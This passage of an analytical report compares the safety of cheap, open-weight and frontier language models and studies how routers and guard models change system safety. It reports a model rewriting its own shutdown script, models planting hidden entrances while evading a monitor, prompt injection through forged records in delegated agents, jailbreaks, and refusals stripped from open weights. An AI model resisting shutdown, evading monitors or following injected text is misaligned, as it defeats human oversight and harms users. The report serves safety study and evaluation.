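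In a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without its provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). A company that downloads the weights doesn't get those guardrails. Even 12% would be far too high for an agent with access to important systems.

CAISI's safeguard tests also compared open-weight models with expensive closed American ones, namely GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus. But a company that wants to save money is more likely to be choosing between an open-weight model and a small closed one such as Haiku 5.5, which costs much less than GLM-5.2. CAISI's comparison doesn't show which of those is safer.

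The American government also has an interest in the outcome. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it quoted the commerce secretary as saying the report showed "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look for outside confirmation, which Struppek and his co-authors provide for DeepSeek. However, CAISI also published favourable results on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

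### Compressed, retrained and distilled copies

A safety score applies to the version tested, and a company may run a different one. The clearest case is a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. CAISI tested only versions of GLM-5.2 with the developer's safety training intact. Because people can make copies without refusals, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2's strong resistance to public jailbreaks therefore offers little protection against someone who can alter the model.

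A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still keep its dangerous abilities. Developers rely on this when they measure how much harm a model could do. For Sonnet 5's biology tests, Anthropic also ran a version without safeguards against harmful use and reported the highest score from any version. In another test, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign more effectively than Opus 5. Safety training mostly affects whether a model will help, so an altered open-weight copy could be nearly as capable as the original and much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

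A less obvious change is compression, in which hosts store a model's parameters with less precision. They often do this to save memory and make the model cheaper to run. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because Z.ai, the model's developer, seemed to serve that version to customers. To check that compression hadn't made the model much worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of science questions and a mathematics exam.

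CAISI's safety results therefore apply to the 8-bit version and may not hold if a host compresses the model further. The exam scores can't show whether they would, because a compressed model could score just as well on science questions and still refuse fewer harmful requests. If compression raised harmful compliance from 1% to 3%, a tester would need about 770 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. CAISI's cyber set has 30, which is enough to identify a model that hardly ever refuses but too few to detect such a small change.

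A company can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. The company in the running example might fine-tune a cheap model (train it further) on thousands of good answers to support tickets. Those answers contain few refusals, so the training would do little to keep the model refusing harmful requests. The company would probably notice if the model became worse at tracking parcels, but not if it became more willing to write a phishing email. It could check by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after training.

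Distillation can weaken refusals in the same way. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of their apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. It also warned that their behaviour and security could differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. The report is a political document that recommends building American alternatives, and its findings don't establish that distillation caused any differences.

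A model trained on another model's answers can also be safer than its predecessor. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources it used to train Haiku 5.5, which did far better than Haiku 4.5 on refusals and prompt injection. The effect on safety probably depends mostly on which answers the developer uses and what safety training follows. For example, a developer who wants a more compliant model can leave refusals out of the training data.

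Distillation can't copy some of an American model's protection. If a separate guard model blocks a request, the blocking isn't part of the main model's parameters, and the distiller gets no answer to train on. The new model may learn the skills in the answers that got through but not when to refuse.

Missing answers could also limit what a distilled model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the American models at building attacks on V8, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. If the public versions of the American models refuse to write complete attacks, their answers contain few examples to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, and Kimi K3 may just not have been capable enough for such hard tasks.

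### When a weak model looks safe

Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of the 41 V8 tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. If the tests had counted only successful attacks, Kimi K3 would have looked like the safest model in the comparison, even though its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying. A test that measures only success can't distinguish a model that refuses to attack from one that tries and fails.

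Haiku 5.5's large apparent safety advantage over Opus 5.5 on covert side tasks has the same problem. Anthropic gave models a job and tested whether they could also do something harmful, such as leaving a secret entrance to a computer system, without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

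Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. Haiku often declined to try, which is a good sign, and the monitor caught most of its attempts, which only means that Haiku was bad at hiding them. The second reason disappears as cheap models improve. For example, a model that tries half the time and evades the monitor in 12% of its attempts would succeed 6% of the time. A more skilful successor that tried equally often but evaded the monitor in 80% of its attempts would succeed 40% of the time.

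The test measures what a model can do when asked, so the 49% doesn't mean Opus plants hidden entrances in half of its ordinary work. When the monitor could read the reasoning, Haiku almost never succeeded. A company that uses monitoring might therefore gain more from keeping the model's reasoning visible to the monitor than from choosing a smaller model.

A more capable model can behave better than any earlier one and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The model took misaligned actions less often, but could do more harm when it did.

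In some tests, capability makes a model safer, which biases the comparison in the other direction. A capable agent may be better at distinguishing its user's instructions from text in a web page, which could partly explain Opus's better results on prompt injection. Tests of harmful answers can also make a weak model look more dangerous than it is. CAISI's biology test measures whether the model complies and how detailed its answer is, but not whether the answer is correct, so a confident answer full of mistakes could get as bad a safety score as a useful one.

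A model's usefulness is a poor guide to its safety. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open-weight models about 39,000 questions. Half were ordinary tasks and half were safety tests covering harmful requests, prompt injection, privacy, bias and other topics. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model specialized for cybersecurity, ranked first for safety and ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters, ranked fourth for usefulness and ninth for safety.

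Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit on answer length. The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B was safest with a limit of 120 tokens, but scored only 40.5% on ordinary tasks. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it scored 79.4% but was less safe. One possible reason is that a refusal fits into 120 tokens and a full harmful answer often doesn't. A company that limits answer length to save money could therefore make a model look safer without making it more likely to refuse.

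The best tests record refusals, attempts and successes separately, because a company that has only the final success rate can't tell whether a model refused or tried and failed. They also compare models of similar ability. CAISI's report allows a rough comparison of this kind, because it places GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, one of the closed models in its safeguard tests.

### How long dangerous capability stays at the frontier

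Cheap models' lack of capability protects the public only until the next few releases, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to six months. Estimates of this lag are fairly consistent across methods.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as cited by Mozilla | Average gap on an index that combines many tests | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
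| CAISI, cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, an evaluation group that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla found that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months. Mozilla favours open-source AI and calls its calculation simplified, but CAISI, which has no such preference, got a similar result for cyber skills.

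By Mozilla's figures, the task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is unreliable because each trend is based on few releases and the gap tends to widen again when a new closed model comes out.

A four-month lag can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

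The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave Kimi its initial access, so most real companies would be harder to attack. But the institutes concluded that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has initial access. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy and found that Kimi was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). If developers find such a problem after release, they can add a guard to a closed model or withdraw it, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

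These lags are for the most capable open-weight models, which aren't always cheap. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. The cheapest open-weight models therefore trail the frontier by more than four months.

Small closed models can catch up quickly too. On four automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model released three months earlier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it is also better at finding vulnerabilities. The release therefore made the cheap model harder to hijack but more useful to an attacker who gets past its refusals.

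The change is clearest in how Anthropic classifies the two Haiku models. In October 2025, it judged Haiku 4.5 to be well below the level of danger that would require the stronger protections it had given Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. A year later, it assumed that Haiku 5.5 could give a person with only basic technical training substantial help in making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made this classification as a precaution, based on automated tests without trials involving people, but it undermines the assumption that a cheap model can't contribute to the most severe harms. Anthropic runs filters on Haiku 5.5 to block requests for such help, while an open-weight model with the same abilities would have filters only if its host added them.

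## Experiments on routed systems

A routed system can be safer than its safest model or less safe than its least safe one. Suppose a company sends the same 100 harmful requests to a cheap model and a frontier model, and each complies with a different 10. A router that sent each of those 20 requests to the model that refuses it would make the system comply with none, while one that always chose the other model would make it comply with all 20. Testing each model separately would show a 90% refusal rate in both cases.

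In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) estimated how much a good router could reduce harmful answers, using published test results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. In randomly drawn pairs of models, the safer model gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time on average, and a perfect router would have cut this to 15.7%.

Weighting each model's score by its share of the traffic doesn't solve the problem, because a router may divide harmful requests between the models quite differently from ordinary ones. Interactions between other components can also cause harm. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a workplace chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal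 report, even though every component may have worked as its developer intended. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when run alone but unsafe together, though the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Which model gets the harmful requests

Kassem and colleagues built a set of 3,087 requests to test whether routers respond to a request's difficulty or just to its topic. The set covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, privacy and safety, and general instructions such as writing and summarizing. Many of the coding and mathematics requests are trivial, such as sorting a list of three numbers, so a weak model can handle them as well as a strong one. The safety part has 50 harmful requests.

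The experiments covered five routers. Three were trained on people's votes with the RouteLLM method. One of these uses matrix factorization, which learns a numerical profile of each model and compares it with the request. The other two are classifiers built on the language models BERT and Llama 3 8B. The remaining two routers are commercial ones from Amazon's Bedrock service, one for Meta's models (Llama 3 8B and 70B) and one for Anthropic's (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The table gives the percentage of requests that each router sent to the stronger model.

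| Router | Simple coding | Simple mathematics | Translation | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 100% | 97.9% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 79.5% | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 48.9% | 50% |

Three of the five routers sent at least 90% of the harmful requests to the weaker model. The Llama-based router split them about evenly between the two models, and Bedrock's router for Meta's models sent most of them to the stronger model. The matrix factorization router sent every trivial coding request to the expensive model, so cost savings alone don't fully explain its choices.

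The consequences were severe for one pair of models, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Mistral 7B complied with every harmful request, with or without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests and resisted one kind of jailbreak, but complied with 60% of requests that used another. The matrix factorization router sent GPT-4o between 2% and 16% of the requests, depending on the type of attack, and sent Mistral 7B the rest. At least 84% of the harmful requests would therefore have succeeded in every case.

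The router's training data may explain part of this. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. That fits the idea that voters had rewarded models for complying, but the researchers didn't check this by retraining a router on different votes.

This test is small and uses old models. It also used the routers' default thresholds, but changing the threshold can change where requests go. On one set of mathematics questions, moving it to between 0.6 and 0.8 cut the share sent to the stronger model from 100% to 0%. For the Bedrock routers, Kassem and colleagues recorded which model got each request but not whether it complied, so Claude 3 Haiku may have refused most of the 90% it received.

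The damage a bad router does depends on the safety gap between its models. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 refuse harmful coding requests about equally often, so a router that sent all such requests to the cheaper model would change little. But the gap between Mistral 7B and GPT-4o on plain requests was 100 percentage points.

People can also manipulate a router, and *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists higher costs, worse answers and access to a less secure model as possible results.

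### A router that predicts safety separately

Zhang and colleagues built a router, SCRouter, that makes separate predictions of how useful and how safe each model's answer would be. It also chooses a limit on the answer's length. With 12 models and 12 limits, it has 144 options for each request, and it scores each option like this:

quality = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × safety

score = (1 − m) × quality − m × cost

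Here w is the estimated probability that the request is a safety matter, and m is the importance the company gives to cost. A small classifier estimates w from the text of the request.

Suppose a general model scores 0.80 for usefulness and 0.40 for safety, and a security model scores 0.60 and 0.90. For a request to write a phishing email, the classifier sets the safety weight w at 0.9. The general model's quality is then 0.44 and the security model's is 0.87. For a question about a parcel, w is 0.1, and their quality is 0.76 and 0.63, respectively. The router therefore picks the security model for the phishing email and the general model for the parcel, unless the difference in cost outweighs the difference in quality.

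The length limit affects both predictions because it may cut an answer off. SCRouter estimates the probability that the answer will fit, then uses it to take a weighted average of the predicted quality of a finished answer and a cut-off one. If an answer has a 30% chance of fitting, and its usefulness would be 0.6 if finished and 0.1 if cut off, the predicted usefulness is 0.25. Cut-off answers are rarely useful but often still safe.

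Zhang and his co-authors scored each router by how much of the gap between random choice and a perfect router it closed, averaged over a range of costs. The best competitor was R2-Router, which chooses among the same 144 options but predicts a single quality score.

| Questions | SCRouter | R2-Router |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar sources | 52.9% | 49.4% |
| Safety, familiar sources | 72.0% | 39.1% |
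| Ordinary, unfamiliar sources | 49.6% | 32.5% |
| Safety, unfamiliar sources | 47.3% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of SCRouter's advantage on familiar sources came from the safety questions, and separate predictions seem to be the main reason. Merging the two predictors into one lowered SCRouter's overall result from 60.9% to 49.9%. Replacing w with a fixed weight for every request lowered it by 6.9 points.

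The result is only partly about harmful requests. Of the nearly 19,000 safety questions, 7,000 concern harmful requests, cyberattacks, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The rest test for problems such as stereotypes, toxic language and leaks of personal information. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so help with a pathogen counts the same as an arithmetic error.

SCRouter did worse on unfamiliar sources mainly because its classifier missed more of their safety questions. The classifier recognized 99.6% of safety questions from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so SCRouter would treat about a quarter of the new safety questions much like ordinary requests. Some of its competitors did worse on these questions than random choice.

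### Routing between guard models

Guard models also come in cheap and expensive versions. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The small guard screens everything, and a router calls the large one only for cases it classifies as hard.

A case is hard if the small guard gets it wrong and the large guard gets it right. Only 5.27% of cases in the WildGuardMix test set were hard. The router learns to recognize them from the small guard's internal state. Calling the large guard whenever the small one is unsure works less well, because the small guard's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large one would do better.

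SafeRoute called the large guard for about 20% of cases on average over six test sets. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard and about 0.750 for the large one. These figures come from the corrected paper, for which the researchers re-ran every experiment after an outsider reported a formatting error.

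| Guard | Harmful answers missed, WildGuardMix | False share of alarms, WildGuardMix | Harmful answers missed, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 33.7% | 32.2% | 14.3% |
| Large guard | 37.9% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeRoute | 35.5% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 25.9% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

On WildGuardMix, SafeRoute scored better only because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed slightly more harmful answers than the small guard alone. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, it missed fewer than either guard.

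Both guards misjudged the same quarter of the harmful answers in WildGuardMix, so even a perfect choice between them would have missed those answers. Fixing these cases requires a better guard, or a model that refuses in the first place.

### When test requests differ from training requests

A company could use one model for every request instead of a safety router, so the router has to beat the best single model. Bhatti and Vaddina found that whether it does depends on how you pick that model. Some evaluations use the model that did best on the test requests, which no company could know in advance. A fairer baseline is the model that did best on the training requests.

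The experiments compared the two baselines in two settings. The first divided the requests at random, so the test requests resembled the training requests. The second held out whole categories of harm from training, so the router had to handle kinds of request it had never seen. The table shows the results for the second setting, with all 44 models available.

| Policy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
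| Router | 8.2% |
| Single model chosen on the training requests | 11.3% |
| Single model chosen afterwards for each test group | 0.0% |

The same router does about 3 points better or about 8 points worse, depending on the baseline. Hindsight reduced harm by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the categories were new, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the split was random.

The router itself also did worse on new categories. Its predictor estimated from a request's text whether a given model would answer harmfully. Given one request that the model would answer harmfully and one that it wouldn't, the predictor rated the harmful case as riskier about 86% of the time on familiar categories and 65% on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. On familiar categories, the router beat even the single model chosen with hindsight. But on new ones, in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on how many models were available,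 it sent every test request to the same model that the fairer baseline had chosen.

The size of these effects varies a lot. Only three of the seven safety test sets met the statistical criterion that the researchers had set in advance. In the main test set, an answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges labelled it harmful. With only one judge, the 11.3-point advantage from hindsight fell to 1.2 points. Hindsight can only help the single model, so the direction of the bias is certain, but a bias of 11 points is unusually large.

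Using a single safe model also has a drawback, since the model with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

This criticism applies in part to SCRouter. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other routers, random choice and a perfect router, but not with a single model chosen in advance. Foundation-Sec-8B, the model that ranked first for safety, might have done nearly as well as SCRouter on the safety questions if it had answered all of them. Lee and colleagues did compare SafeRoute with the obvious single choice, the large guard, and SafeRoute's average score was barely higher. Its main advantage was speed, as it took about half as long as the large guard on HarmBench.

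### Frontier planners with cheap helpers

For agents, a more basic problem is that a router that reads only the user's request chooses a model before the agent opens the file or web page containing an attack. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests for agents, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. One of the older models in that test was already almost perfect, so the gain could be larger elsewhere.

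Routers that switch models during a task, like Khalil's, can react to what the agent reads. But testers can't evaluate these routers by combining recordings of each model working alone. *The Replay Gap* (2026) switched models partway through agents' tasks and found that an early switch changed the very next action in about three quarters of runs. Runs also diverged without a switch, but much less often. After an early switch, testers relying on recordings would judge 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that never arose.

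Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran live tests of frontier models with cheaper helpers in two commercial coding agents that can delegate work, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 was in charge of Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol was in charge of the weaker GPT-5.6-terra in Codex.

The agents used a folder of records to answer 180 questions about fictional events. The researchers added forged records that supported the wrong answer and left the genuine ones in place. A careful reader could spot the forgeries, because they were dated before the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The table gives the share of questions on which the forgeries misled the agents.

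| Product and forgery | Frontier model alone | Cheap model alone | Frontier model with cheap helper | Frontier model with equal helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, one forged note | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |

The failures came from having a weaker model read a folder that contained forgeries, not from delegation itself. A frontier model with an equally capable helper almost never failed, and agents with cheap helpers did not fail when the folder contained no forgeries.

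The paper's title overstates the result. With five forged documents, Opus and Haiku together failed a little over half as often as Haiku did alone. The frontier models were also sometimes easy to fool. GPT-5.6-sol, working alone, was fooled by another kind of forgery on 172 of the 180 questions. A cheap helper adds the most risk when it can't spot a problem that the frontier model could have spotted.

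Information lost in the helper's summary may explain part of the effect. When Opus read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing source details every time. Haiku's reports noted this problem in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus accepted the false answer in 22% of cases where the report noted the problem and 64% where it didn't. But this pattern didn't appear with the single forged note, so there must be other causes.

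Wang and Mannby forced the frontier models to delegate. In Claude Code, they did this by removing Opus's own tools for reading files. The results therefore show what happens when the frontier model relies on a helper's report, not how often it would do so in normal use. The attack didn't work in another test, where the records were in a code repository and a single search could check a claim.

These systems also resisted forgeries that gave the reader an explicit instruction. By contrast, Mane's local model usually followed a planted instruction, and Haiku 4.5 did poorly against more persistent attackers. A few fixed forgeries are a much easier test than an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

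In one test, requiring the helper to quote the original record cut the number of wrong answers from 15 out of 40 to 3. Just adding a warning that the records might be unreliable cut it to 1, but the difference between 3 and 1 isn't meaningful with so few questions. The frontier model made no mistakes when it had to read the record itself, but that costs far more than adding a warning.

A strong model can sometimes correct a weak one without any special check. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a tiny model on the user's device starts each answer and a large model in the cloud finishes it. The tiny model refused 31 (39%) of 80 requests that a model shouldn't answer. The large model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless ending, which raised the share handled safely to 80%. The experiment doesn't include the large model working alone, which might have done better.

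Few other studies have tested mixed teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested five Claude models in teams of agents, but every agent in a team ran on the same model. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports pilot data in which Llama models that could review code on their own became less reliable at reading it in a team. The paper recommends that companies test the whole team before substituting a cheaper model.

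### From laboratory requests to real traffic

Harmful requests are far rarer in ordinary business traffic than in these tests, so a larger share of the answers a guard blocks would be harmless. About 17% of the answers in WildGuardMix are harmful. Suppose the company with 360,000 support questions a month would get harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 of them. At SafeRoute's error rates on WildGuardMix, the guard would catch about 230 of the 360 harmful answers and block about 8,700 harmless ones. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on parcel questions, which are easier to judge than many of the harmless test items, such as a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*. But even with a tenth as many false alarms, a company might well switch the guard off.

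SCRouter's mistakes are less disruptive for users. Its classifier mislabelled about 13% of ordinary questions from unfamiliar sources, but those users would get an answer from a model chosen for safety instead of being blocked. This is a reason to put some safety effort into the router as well as the guard.

Real conversations are also often longer than the single messages used in SCRouter's tests. According to Xue and colleagues, 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real ones, have several turns, and most routers use only the latest message. Someone could spread a harmful request over five harmless-looking messages, and a router might send each one to a different model. Xue's router uses the conversation's history, but only to predict quality and cost. SCRouter's tests were also limited to open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters.

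Attackers adapt as well, including to systems that rely on a model's own warnings. Bhatti and Vaddina studied published attempts to plant instructions in the material that agents load. An attacker who knew which model was running and worded the attack to suit it cut the share of attacks that GPT-5.4 flagged from 22.6% to 3.0%. Bhatti and Vaddina then simulated a system that used such flags to decide when to hand the task to another model. Whether the attack raised or lowered harm depended mostly on how well the other model resisted it. A company that relies on flags therefore has to test the backup model too.

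They suggest using software outside the model to limit what an agent can do, for example by blocking it from sending data to unknown addresses. This would work even if every model in the system were fooled. Their evidence for it is weak. No attacks succeeded in 130 test episodes under each of four such policies, but the logs contain no sign that any software blocked an action, so the models may have declined to carry out the attacks.

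The experiments partly support the system argument, since a router or guard can greatly change a system's safety without changing its models. But they don't support moving all safety effort to routers and guards. A router can't pick a refusal if every available model complies, and a guard's results still depend on the model behind it. If Haiku 5.5 complies with 15.7% of harmful coding requests and a guard misses 35.5% of the resulting answers, about 5.6% of requests still get a harmful answer, assuming the two fail independently. Halving either rate would cut this to 2.8%, so effort is better directed at whichever rate is easier to halve.

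## What developers' reports and laws show about where effort goes

No public record breaks down safety spending by model tier, so the evidence is indirect and comes from developers' documents and from laws. All of this evidence can mislead, because a developer might publish a long report on a model it has done little to make safe, or a two-page report on a small model it trained carefully.

### Disclosed spending

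Developers' securities filings may not show how much they spend on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes its duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. But American accounting rules let a company report research costs without splitting them between safety and other work, or between one model and another. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 under rules that don't require the split either.

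*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing, including $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has a reason to do that, so the filing's lack of emphasis on safety is weak evidence that Anthropic spends little on it.

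According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Research driven by AI itself took about 12%. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the set of measures that includes this estimate, and Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs.

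The 6% figure covers one week at one company. It leaves out salaries and, because it counts only research and development, probably also the guard models that screen customers' traffic. It also isn't broken down by model, and a breakdown could make safety effort look concentrated at the frontier even if every model had the same safety training data. Training on one example takes more computing for a larger model, so if a developer used the same safety examples for a small model and for one twenty times as large, the large model would account for 95% of the safety computing.

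Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed ledger. Each entry would record a workload's type, its user, the model involved and the GPU-hours it took (hours of work by one AI chip). Their example includes a small model named m5-mini and a classifier that detects misuse. They want to verify that companies have moved computing away from making models more capable, but an auditor could use the same entries to add up safety work by model. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could exceed everything Anthropic used for safety research that week, which was 6% of its research computing alone.

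### The record for three models

Documents about individual models are more informative than the spending figures. The table compares Anthropic's June 2026 flagship models with its small Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2.

| | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Anthropic's own, plus METR's on 38 hard software tasks | Anthropic's own, with only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons | CAISI's tests of cyber skills |
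| Alignment tests | Mythos 5 is a main subject of a long assessment of misalignment | Anthropic's tests of covert side tasks, among others | CAISI's tests of hijacking and refusals |
| Outside review | METR, before release | Prompt-injection attacks built by Gray Swan | CAISI, after release |
| Deployed safeguards | On Fable 5, classifiers that check every request and can pass it to an Opus model | Filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons | Safety training, plus whatever filters a host adds |

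The small closed model is closer to the flagships than to the open-weight model in the safety effort it received. Its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities and misalignment and put filters in front of it. Two of the three columns come from Anthropic, though, and other companies' small models may have received less attention.

Outside review differs more. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tests couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. Using these results, background information and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

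METR's (2026) review of Mythos 5.1 was broader. METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic staff member, and had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR asked whether the model could take over AI research, and there is little point in asking that about a small model if a much more capable one can't do it. Some of the gap in outside review therefore comes from the choice of question. The same choice shaped METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It did not cover support assistants built on cheap models.

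Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses even more on the most capable models. Its assessment of misalignment starts on page 17 and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model used only internally. The part on all of Anthropic's other models starts on page 75, and the next heading is on page 76. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and a short passage may be enough if the argument for the strongest model also covers weaker ones. Whether it does cover them matters for a routed system.

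### When a larger sibling stands in for a small model

Developers often treat tests of a large model as covering a small one too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, focused on the main fast model and the main reasoning model and put evaluations of the others in an appendix. However, OpenAI applied its newest safety training method to all the GPT-5 models, including the smaller ones.

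The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, turns this habit into a rule. A signatory can do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. For example, it doesn't need independent outside evaluators for the new model. To qualify, the new model mustn't raise materially different risks, and its scores on light tests relevant to risk should generally be no higher than the first model's.

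This works reasonably well for dangerous capabilities. If a large model can't give useful help with a pathogen, a related model that scores lower on the same biology tests probably can't either. Someone still has to test the smaller model, because Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or beat the larger Sonnet 5 on those tests.

Relying on tests of a larger sibling model works badly for failures that capability can prevent. Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests about as often as Opus 5.5 but is about seven times as vulnerable to prompt injection, even though the two share a developer and probably many training methods. A company that relied on Opus's results would judge Haiku's refusals about right but badly underestimate that vulnerability.

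### Sending sensitive conversations to a stronger model

Some products use routing as a safeguard. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models spend longer on the context of a request, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

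The router chose a model for each message, and ChatGPT told users which model was active if they asked. Some subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o complained when the router sent parts of their conversations to another model. To them, the safeguard seemed to replace a product they were paying for without their permission.

Within weeks, OpenAI changed the design, moving safety effort from an expensive model to a cheaper one. In early October, it trained GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, to recognize and respond to distress, and began sending it the sensitive parts of conversations so that people would get help sooner.

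Later in October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. If a detector missed one in ten of them, 120,000 people a week would get the default model's answer. Improving the detector helps, and so does training the default model to respond well to the people the detector misses.

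### Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model

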